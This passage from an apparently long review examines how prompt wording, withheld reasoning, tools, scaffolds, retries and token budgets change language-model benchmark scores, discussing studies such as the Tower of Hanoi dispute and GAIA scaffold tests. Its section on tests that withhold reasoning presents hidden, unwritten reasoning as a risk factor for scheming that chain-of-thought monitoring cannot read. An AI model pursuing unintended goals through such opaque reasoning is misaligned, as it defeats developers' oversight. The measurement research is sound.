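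Results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, support this explanation. BoolQ's standard prompt already told the models to answer with only "Yes" or "No", and the request for brevity did not narrow the gap between small and large models, which went from 23.5 to 24.3 points. The study's own explanation is that these questions require combining information from several sentences. In a hand check of 200 replies, the scorer had read 98.5% correctly. But the 115 problems account for only about 8% of all replies, so scoring mistakes could be much more common among them.

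The choice of problems also favoured the brief prompt. The researcher picked the 115 because the large models had done badly on them with one particular wording, so almost any other wording would probably have raised their scores. By the same logic, the small models should have done worse with a new prompt, but they lost only three points, so the selection is unlikely to explain the whole gain. A third prompt that changed the wording without asking for brevity would have shown how much the selection contributed.

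The reversals in the title come from two benchmarks. The large models went from 13 points behind the small ones to 8 ahead on GSM8K, and from 27 behind to 16 ahead on MMLU-STEM, a set of science and maths questions. GSM8K is better evidence for the study's explanation because its answers are numbers and neither prompt asked for a letter. But the reversals cover only 13 problems on GSM8K and 11 on MMLU-STEM. Overall, larger models did better than smaller ones on 715 of the 1,485 problems.

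Together with Hu and Frank's work, these results show why a comparison can be unfair even when every model gets the same prompt. A small model may lose points because an instruction is hard to follow, while a large one may lose points for answering in full sentences when the prompt doesn't specify a format.

### Tests that withhold reasoning on purpose

Some researchers prevent models from writing out their reasoning to learn how much a model can work out internally. Developers can monitor written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but reasoning inside the model's layers is harder to read. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, describes such opaque reasoning as a key risk factor for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

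Greenblatt estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, answering immediately, solves half of the easy mathematics problems that take a person 3.5 minutes. This duration, called the time horizon, had been doubling every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated how long each problem would take a typical participant in the AIME competition, and no people were timed, so the trend is probably more reliable than the figure in minutes.

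A purer test is to ask a question that requires several facts in sequence, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Before writing anything, the model must recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Earlier results were mixed. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts so that the models could not have memorised the combined answer. They could not combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

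In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt used real facts and chose the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Some prompts also included filler, which was simply the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question:

| Model | Two facts | Two facts, with filler | Three facts | Three facts, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
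| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4, from 2023, reached only 9.7% on two facts and 3.9% on three. No model did much better than chance on four.

The filler helps even though it contains no information about the question, probably because each extra token gives the model another column of layers in which to work on the question before it answers. The columns run in parallel, so they allow more computation but not a longer chain of dependent steps. Unlike written reasoning, the filler is fixed in advance, so it cannot carry an intermediate result back to the bottom layer.

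Repeating the problem has a similar effect. On questions that asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died, Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% with a prompt that had no examples. Stating the problem five times raised this to 84.7%, and adding ten solved examples to the repeated problem raised it only one more point, to 85.7%. On the competition mathematics problems, repetition raised the model's score from 45% to 51%.

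Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) found the same effect independently in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with each prompt written either once or twice in a row, and told the models not to reason. Repeating the prompt gave significantly better results in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worse results in none. Their significance threshold was lenient, but chance alone would have produced only three or four significant improvements and about as many significant declines.

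The researchers explain that a model reads from left to right, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it. In one of their tests, the prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th, so the model processes the names before it reaches the request. If the prompt is repeated, the model can process the names again with the request already in view. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this task from 21% to 97%. When the researchers let the models reason step by step, repetition won only 5 of 28 comparisons and lost one. They point out that reasoning often starts by restating the question, which would bring much of the same benefit.

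Leviathan and colleagues also padded prompts with full stops to the length of a repeated prompt, but this did not help. Greenblatt's filler did help, but mostly for the most capable models, many of which are newer than those they tested. Models may therefore have gained the ability to use filler later than the ability to benefit from a repeated prompt.

Because of these gains, a low score without reasoning is weak evidence of a limit on what a model can do internally. A tester who gave Opus 4.5 the sums once, with no examples, would have measured a 35% failure rate, compared with 15% when the sums were repeated. To estimate such a limit, a tester should try repeating the problem, adding filler and including solved examples, then report the best result.

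The measurement is also becoming harder because many leading models no longer let users turn reasoning off. Gemini 3 Pro was already one of these, so Greenblatt got it to answer directly by writing the start of its reply and including 20 solved examples, and counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. This unusual setup may have lowered the model's scores, but it may also have raised them if the service relaying the replies sometimes left out reasoning the model had done.

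## Tools and scaffolds

A minimal run gives the model no tools. How much this matters depends on the task, because a tool can do calculations, keep track of information, or supply facts that the model never learned. Once a model has tools, its score also depends on the scaffold, which determines when and how it can use them.

### What a tool replaces

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $n$ disks, the player moves the top $n-1$ to the middle peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, and then moves the other $n-1$ on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

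$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1$$

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks takes at least 32,767 moves. A model without tools has to write out every move and keep track of every disk. If each move takes ten tokens, the answer is more than 300,000 tokens long. Even a model that could write an answer that long, with a 99.99% chance of getting each move right, would have only about a 4% chance of finishing without a mistake.

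A model that can run code needs to write only a short program:

```python
def move(n, start, spare, target):
    if n > 0:
        move(n - 1, start, target, spare)
        print(n, start, target)
        move(n - 1, spare, start, target)

move(15, "A", "B", "C")
```

With the tool, the model still has to recall the method or work it out, but the computer does the calculation and keeps track of the disks. The test then measures whether the model and the computer together can solve the puzzle, rather than whether the model alone can carry out a long procedure exactly.

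Web search supplies facts that a model lacks. If a country changed its leader after a model's training ended, the model can't work out the new leader's name by reasoning. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six models on factual questions and on arithmetic problems such as multiplications and logarithms. Working search results raised average accuracy on the factual questions from 53% to 94%, and a working code tool raised it on the arithmetic problems from 86% to almost 100%.

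### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known dispute about withholding tools began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), in which Apple researchers tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line have to swap sides. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks. The researchers could make each puzzle harder by adding pieces, and a program checked every move.

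Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, on puzzles of different sizes. Each model had 25 attempts at each size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, but no tools. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had a fundamental limit.

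Critics replied that the models had run out of tokens. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) calculated that 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not 13. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) made a similar calculation and called the collapse a "resource cliff". But a solution for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that models end long answers early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long.

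The length limit doesn't explain the errors that Shojaee and colleagues found with eight disks. The first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, whereas a model that had only shortened its answer would have made legal moves until it stopped. The limit is, however, a good objection to the results for 13 or more disks, which the team later removed.

Khan and colleagues also point out that small errors add up. A model that gets each move right 99.99% of the time has only a 44% chance of solving 13 disks, so failing a long puzzle does not show that it misunderstood the method. Accumulated error must explain some of the decline, but larger puzzles also seem to have made each move less reliable. If each move were equally reliable at every size, the first mistake would tend to come at about the same point regardless of the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct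 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

The River Crossing tests had a more serious flaw. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that a boat that holds $k$ people, where $k$ is two or three, can carry at most $2k-1$ pairs across. The Apple team tested a three-person boat with six or more pairs, which is impossible to solve, and counted every attempt as a failure. They later dropped those cases. The remaining results are still some of the strongest evidence in their paper, because the models mostly failed with just three pairs. That puzzle has an 11-move solution, so length limits and accumulated errors are unlikely to explain the failures. The team suggests that the models had seen fewer River Crossing solutions in training.

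In response to another criticism, the team reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, and its accuracy still collapsed, usually at smaller puzzle sizes. On the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, R1 solved 18% of attempts with sampling and none at temperature zero. In Blocks World, its accuracy collapsed at 30 blocks with sampling and at four at temperature zero. A greedy test would have greatly underestimated how large a puzzle R1 could sometimes solve.

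### Letting the models write code

Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Most answers were correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens, although there were too few trials for a precise estimate. Only the form of the answer changed, so the models did not need to run any code. The result shows that they could write the method as code, which is a common programming exercise. It does not contradict the Apple team's finding that models given the method could not carry it out by hand.

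Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, had four models write Python programs and ran the programs to get the answers. Without Python, all four failed every attempt at the largest versions of these puzzles, with 13 disks, 13 blocks or 13 checkers of each colour. With Python, they succeeded this many times out of five:

| Puzzle | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3 with reasoning |
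|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Blocks World | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Checker Jumping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models also failed Checker Jumping with only three checkers of each colour. That board has just 140 possible arrangements, which a simple program could search almost instantly, so the models must have failed to write a suitable program.

Song, Yue and Zhang also tried a scratchpad, which let a model spread its answer over up to five replies. No model solved the nine-disk puzzle this way, which is further evidence that the length limit did not cause the collapse. Their River Crossing results are less reliable. They report that DeepSeek-R1 solved puzzles with 7 to 13 pairs, but they also say they kept the Apple team's boat size, which makes those puzzles unsolvable. Either the boat was larger than they say or their checker accepted invalid answers.

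Khan and colleagues describe a case where tools changed the outcome. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed to get five pairs across a river in a boat that held three, and it sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. With Python, it solved a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat that held four. Its first method failed, but it found the fault by simulating the moves and switched to another method. GPT-4o also had Python, but it used a faulty method and did not detect that its solution broke the rules.

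The 20-pair puzzle is easier than it sounds because a boat for four lets two pairs cross together and one pair bring the boat back. Repeating this gets any number of pairs across without separating anyone from their agent. The case study is therefore better evidence that o4-mini could test and correct its own work than that it could handle a much harder problem.

Shojaee and colleagues defend their ban on tools by comparing the models to students who have to solve integrals by hand in an exam. The teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out what the students understand. This is a good reason to withhold tools when testing unaided reasoning. They also argue that results with tools would reveal nothing about a model's understanding of the problem, but writing the right program takes some understanding of the puzzle. In the replies, DeepSeek-R1 solved Blocks World five times as often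 as DeepSeek-V3, though both had the same Python interpreter.

A correct answer obtained with a tool can still come with poor reasoning. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka studied 1,679 competition-level maths problems for which code was helpful. They found that models often used a program's output in place of an argument, and gave solutions that looked correct but had no coherent justification.

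The models in the original dispute are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness on other tasks. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Opus on problems about circuits of increasing depth. At a depth of 15, Sol solved all ten problems without tools and Opus solved six. Both solved all ten when they could run code. At a greater depth, accuracy was 1% without tools and 88% with them.

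*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) estimates that unaided models have about a 50% chance of completing a task with 20 exact steps. This 50% threshold ranged from about 19 to 31 steps, and using a tool was far more reliable across the study's 12 systems and eight kinds of task. The 20-step estimate cannot apply to every task, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. That puzzle may be easier per step because its moves follow a regular pattern.

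### When the tool is wrong

These gains depend on the tool returning correct information. To test what happens when it doesn't, Yang and colleagues also altered the tool results that 14 models received. In search results, they replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. For the code tool, they changed the numbers that the program printed.

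On questions that a model usually answered correctly without a tool, the models gave the planted wrong answer 56% of the time with search and 34% with code. For example, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they had no tool, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered search results. Other tasks needed a calculation as well as either a search or a summary from another model. Average accuracy on these tasks was above 98% when both results were correct and between 20% and 26% when both were wrong.

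When two Qwen reasoning models gave the wrong number from the code tool, their reasoning mentioned a conflict at least 88% of the time and contained the correct number at least 64% of the time. The source of the number also seemed to matter. Six models adopted wrong numbers from the code tool 40% of the time, but only 2% of the time when the user supplied the same numbers. Telling the models to verify conflicting results reduced the rate for the code tool from 40% to 30% without lowering accuracy when the tool worked.

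Whether an unreliable tool is worth having depends on how often it is wrong and how well the model does alone. If the tool misleads the model on a share $e$ of the questions, then

$$\text{accuracy with the tool} = (1-e) \times a_{\text{right}} + e \times a_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $a_{\text{right}}$ and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ are the model's accuracies with correct and incorrect results. For the six models on arithmetic, $a_{\text{right}}$ was 99.8%. Since they adopted the wrong number 40.2% of the time, $a_{\text{wrong}}$ was at most 59.8%. Their accuracy without the tool was 85.7%, so the tool would do more harm than good if it were wrong on more than about 35% of the problems, and perhaps at a lower rate.

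The same calculation for search gives a limit of about 60%, because the models knew far fewer of the answers to begin with. A code tool would very rarely print wrong results for a third of all sums, but misleading search results are more common. They are likely to do the most harm on questions the model could already answer.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Two systems with the same model can also get different scores because their scaffolds differ. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) measured this with five models on GAIA, whose tasks involve web browsing and files. The study covered 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, with three attempts at each question.

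The first scaffold, ReAct, has the model alternate between reasoning and using tools. In the second, the model takes three roles in turn, as a planner, an actor that uses the tools, and a rater that reviews the result. In the third, the model writes a full plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. Here are the Level 2 results, leaving out runs that a technical fault at Anthropic had interrupted:

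| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 points |

Starace predicted that the scaffold would matter less for more capable models. This was true of the Claude models at Level 1, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But at Level 2 Opus had the largest gap of all, so the choice of scaffold does not necessarily matter less for a better model.

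The 28-point gap is probably too high an estimate of the effect of the scaffold's structure. The technical fault ended 43 of the 258 Opus runs with the three-role scaffold, and leaving them out assumes they would have succeeded as often as the rest. The fault occurred after the software had removed earlier tool calls from the conversation, so it may have affected longer and harder runs more often. Counting the interrupted runs as wrong reduces the gap to 14 points.

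ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds. It had a web browser, while they had a search tool and a text editor, so some of Opus's gain may come from better tools.

The fairest comparison is between the two scaffolds with identical tools. Opus's scores differed by only about one point, but Haiku scored 26 points lower with the planner and executor than with the three roles, while Gemini scored 11 points higher. A scaffold's structure can evidently change scores a lot, and a structure that helps one model can hurt another.

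A different model ranks first under each scaffold in the table. With only 86 questions, leads of four to seven points could be due to the choice of questions. Opus also loses first place if the interrupted runs count as wrong. These results are better evidence that scores depend on the scaffold than that any particular ranking is correct.

Starace turned off reasoning for every model to control costs, which may have made the scaffolds more important. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) compared direct answers to logic puzzles with a loop in which the model made moves, checked the board for broken rules and corrected itself. The loop added 4.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, but up to 30 points for models without strong reasoning. A planning step may similarly add less to a model that already plans while reasoning. On GAIA, though, even a model that reasons well needs tools to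 find information it doesn't have.

### Do scaffolds change rankings?

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked for such effects across the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on about eight benchmarks. Many of the models ran with both a general-purpose scaffold and one designed for the benchmark. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. On ScienceAgentBench, models were cheaper to run and more accurate with a scaffold that had them debug their own programs. On GAIA, changing the scaffold helped some models and hurt others, as in Starace's study.

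Gundlach and colleagues also report that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance than models did. This result accounts for the price of each run, so it concerns what a user gets for a given amount of money. It does not mean that replacing a weak model with a strong one matters less than changing the scaffold. Most of the scaffolds also ran on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate the scaffold's effect from the benchmark's. They tried to correct for this by first accounting for differences between benchmarks.

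Some scaffolds sample several answers, then choose one or take a majority vote. A tester using such a scaffold may record one attempt per question even though the model made several. If the tester compares the result with a minimal run, the difference combines the effect of tools with the effect of extra attempts.

Studies disagree on whether changing the scaffold changes how models rank. Gundlach and colleagues found that the order changed considerably on most benchmarks, though not on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. Ndzomga (2026), as cited by Starace, studied 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations and found that the order stayed stable, although the scores became harder to predict. As with changes to the prompt, both results could be right if the models in one study were closer in ability than those in the other.

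Scaffolds may also matter less for some properties than for others. Gringras (2026) ran 62,808 safety tests on six leading models in four configurations and found that scaffolds had little effect on measured safety when the test format was the same. A model can often refuse a harmful request without looking anything up or running a program, so a scaffold would plausibly change its refusals less than its success on GAIA.

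To predict performance in practice, Gundlach and colleagues recommend using the scaffold that people will actually use. To find the most that a model can do, they recommend trying several scaffolds and taking the best result. The highest of several scores is likely to include some luck, so the tester should run the winning scaffold again on questions that were not used to choose it.

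## Feedback, retries and larger token budgets

A minimal run ends with the model's first answer. People usually reread their work, test it or show it to someone, and then revise it. An evaluation can let a model do the same, and the model's score then depends on what information it gets between answers and how many tokens it may use.

### What a second chance adds

Suppose a model writes a program to sort a list of dates, and the program wrongly drops repeated dates. A tester could respond in four ways:

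| Second chance | Example | New information |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading | A request to check the program for mistakes | None |
| Error message or test result | A test expected five dates and the program returned four | One case in which the program fails |
| Comment from a person or another model | An explanation that the program uses a structure that cannot hold duplicates | A diagnosis, which may be wrong |
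| Correctness feedback | A message that the program is wrong | This program is not the answer |

Rereading can still help when checking an answer is easier than finding one. For example, it is easier to check that 89 × 97 = 8,633 than to find those factors. A comment can contain almost the whole solution, and the score then partly measures the commenter's ability. Correctness feedback lets the model rule out a wrong answer or stop at a correct one, but it doesn't show what went wrong.

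### Rereading without new information

By 2023, several groups had reported large gains from asking models to correct their own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these gains came from using the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer a question, then look for problems in the answer and answer again, up to twice.

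| Model and test | First answer | Reviews that stop at a correct answer | Two reviews with no outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

If reviewing stops once the answer is correct, it can raise the score but never lower it. It also rewards guessing. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so trying two of the four remaining options at random would fix half of the wrong answers. That alone would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, which is most of the gain in the table.

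Without the stopping signal, GPT-3.5 often replaced correct answers. In one GSM8K problem, it correctly worked out that a man spends $75 on yogurt in 30 days. When asked to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake that wasn't there. The losses for GPT-4 are less certain, because Huang and colleagues tested it on only 200 questions from each dataset.

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" also found that independent attempts could be more accurate than debate for the same number of responses. On GSM8K, copies of GPT-3.5 that debated one another's answers scored 83.0% after nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%. The paper attributed another reported gain from self-review to a poor first prompt. The model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the review prompt made clear that it had to include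 them all. When the first prompt included that instruction, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts in its first response, and a review lowered this to 75.1%.

Whether a review raises the score also depends on how many answers were right to begin with. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are correct, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and $h$ the share of correct answers that it spoils. Then

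$$\text{change in score} = (1-a)f - ah$$

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, uses this formula to analyse 29 open-weight models. Here are three of the results (BoolQ is the yes-or-no reading test):

| Model and test | Correct at first | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers spoiled | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
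| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, but the larger one changed a far smaller share of its correct answers to wrong ones. Its score still fell because it had so many correct answers to begin with. If a model corrects a fraction $f$ of its wrong answers and changes a fraction $h$ of its correct answers to wrong ones, a review leaves its score unchanged when its initial accuracy is $a = f/(f+h)$. For the larger model, that accuracy is 86.5%, and it started above that.

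The smaller model's first score is suspiciously low, since models of that size often solve most of GSM8K. Its first prompt may have left it little room to reason, so part of the gain could come from a second chance to work through the problems. Overall, reviews lowered the score in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test. The effect also depended on the wording of the review prompt. On BoolQ, stronger encouragement to change an answer turned more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct.

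*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found that reviews help newer models most when answers are easy to check. One of its tests asks for true-or-false values that make a long logical formula true, which a model can check by putting the values into the formula. Another uses expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

| Model | Logical formulas | HLE |
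|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (formulas) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (HLE) | 97.0% → 100% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

On the formulas, reviews almost never turned a correct answer into a wrong one. On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about three quarters of its correct answers and gained a slightly larger number of new ones, which suggests that many of its answers were guesses. Stav and colleagues compared each review with a single first answer, and did not test whether a vote over several answers would have done as well with the same compute.

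A minimal run with a reasoning mode on already includes some rereading, because the model checks its work before it answers. This ability may not come entirely from reasoning training. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in models' chains of thought and found that even models without training in long reasoning often corrected them before finishing the answer.

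An extra review should therefore add less for reasoning models, but there is little evidence for this. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, one of the reasoning models Zhang tested, went from 1,220 correct answers on GSM8K to 1,216 after a review. But about half of its first attempts had hit a 1,024-token limit on reasoning, so the result doesn't show what a review adds to finished reasoning.

### Error messages and comments

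An error message gives the model something specific to fix, but a repair also costs an attempt. Suppose a new program for a certain problem passes its tests with probability $p$, and a repair of a failed program passes with probability $r$. The chance of success with two programs is then

$$\text{two new programs: } p + (1-p)p \qquad \text{one program and a repair: } p + (1-p)r$$

Repair is better only if $r$ is greater than $p$. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, found that the two tend to rise together, because easier problems are easier to solve and to repair. In their experiments, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama received the error message from a failed program, explained the bug and wrote a new version. They compared the results with pass@k for the same number of new programs.

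The gains from repair were often small. For GPT-4 on APPS, a set of programming challenges, writing ten programs and repairing each failure once worked 1.05 times as well as only writing new programs. Writing two programs and repairing each failure ten times worked slightly worse than only writing new ones. Starting with more programs makes it more likely that one of them is nearly right.

Better explanations helped much more. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time when it explained the bug itself and 52.6% of the time when a human programmer explained it. Evidently, GPT-4 could fix many bugs once a person had explained them, though it could not diagnose them itself even when given the error message.

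*MINT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models on 586 tasks in reasoning, programming and a simulated household. A model had up to five turns, in which it could run Python code or propose an answer. If its first proposal was wrong, it was told so and could make one more. In a separate test, GPT-4 played a user who commented on the model's work.

| Model | One turn | Five turns | Five turns with comments from GPT-4 |
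|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 26.4% | 39.9% | 50.0% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 12.1% | 45.9% | 52.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.7% | 36.2% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4 | Not reported | 69.5% | 68.8% |

Claude 2 scored more than twice as high as Claude Instant 1 with one turn but fell behind with three or more. Someone who planned to work with a model over several turns would have chosen the wrong one based on a single-attempt test. GPT-3.5's rise is less informative because its low starting score is largely a result of Wang and colleagues removing the tasks it could finish within two turns. For every model, the gain from one turn to five also combines the effects of code, extra working and a second proposal.

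GPT-4 gained nothing from its own comments, which is consistent with Huang and colleagues' results. Comments from other models changed GPT-3.5's score by between −14.0 and +15.2 points. Skill at the tasks did not guarantee useful comments, and one version of Code Llama raised GPT-3.5's score by 3.2 points despite solving far fewer tasks than GPT-3.5.

### Guessing with correctness feedback

Correctness feedback can raise a score even if the model knows nothing about the question. On a question with $m$ options, a guesser who never repeats an answer has a $j/m$ chance of being right within $j$ submissions. If a model knows the answers to a share $s$ of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is

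$$s + (1-s)\frac{j}{m}$$

With four options, this gives:

| Submissions allowed | Guesser who knows nothing | Model that knows 40% of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 55% |
| 2 | 50% | 70% |
| 3 | 75% | 85% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

On a four-option question, each extra submission narrows the gap between a model that knows the answer and one that guesses, and with four submissions the gap disappears. MINT dropped multiple-choice questions with fewer than four options because they were too easy to guess, but a guesser with two proposals would still get half of the four-option questions right. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) removed all multiple-choice questions from HLE, leaving open questions, which are usually harder to guess.

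Whether the higher score is misleading depends on how people will use the model. McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback most realistic where an outside check exists, such as running code or verifying a formal proof. An attacker also finds out at once whether a password works. A scientist with an open question usually has no such check. Even where feedback exists, it may come too late, as when a doctor learns a treatment was wrong because the patient got worse.

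### Seven benchmarks with millions of tokens

McFadyen and colleagues carried out the most thorough recent study of retries and token budgets, mainly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The five main benchmarks were:

- TerminalBench, which sets tasks on a computer's command line
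- SWE-Bench Pro, which uses real software engineering problems
- FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems
- HLE, without its multiple-choice questions
- HealthBench Hard, which scores answers in medical conversations against doctors' criteria

The study also used earlier AISI results on two cybersecurity benchmarks. Ten models attempted a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Five models attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

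On the main benchmarks, each model attempted every task five times under each of two conditions. In the no-feedback condition, the software acknowledged each submission without revealing whether it was correct. In the feedback condition, the software reported whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. The model could then try again, up to 999 times. Runs ended early if the model kept submitting the same answer. When a conversation grew too long, the software replaced the older parts with a summary.

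The table shows how much the average score, with both conditions combined, rose from the usual published budget to the study's much larger one. Where published budgets vary, the comparison starts from the highest. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in the budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
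|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| HLE | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising token budgets above their usual levels would improve scores little on the two software benchmarks. This is convincing for SWE-Bench Pro, but the gain on TerminalBench was small mostly because the budget increase was small. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. The starting budget of 7.3 million tokens was also generous, because it corresponds to a time limit of 3.3 hours, while the median TerminalBench task allows 15 minutes.

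On HLE, correctness feedback nearly doubled the gain from a larger budget, from 8.3 points to 15.5. Many of the extra tokens went on short new attempts at an answer. The next table shows how much scores rose between the first submission and the last, so its gains overlap with those above:

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with correctness feedback |
|---|---|---|
| HLE | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |
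| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points |
| HealthBench | 12.7 points | 15.7 points |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 points | 12.4 points |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points |

Feedback had a statistically significant effect on eventual success only for HLE and SWE-Bench Pro. One likely reason is that models could run code on FrontierMath and the two software benchmarks, so they saw error messages even in the no-feedback condition. On HLE they had no tools, so correctness feedback was their only outside information.

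In the runs without feedback, a task counted as solved if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. The gains therefore resemble gains in pass@k more than gains in final-answer accuracy. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the last submission, results were lower on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to keep a correct solution.

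### Older and newer models

The newer models' measured lead over older ones also grew with larger token budgets. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 stopped improving fairly early as the budget grew, while the later models mostly kept improving.

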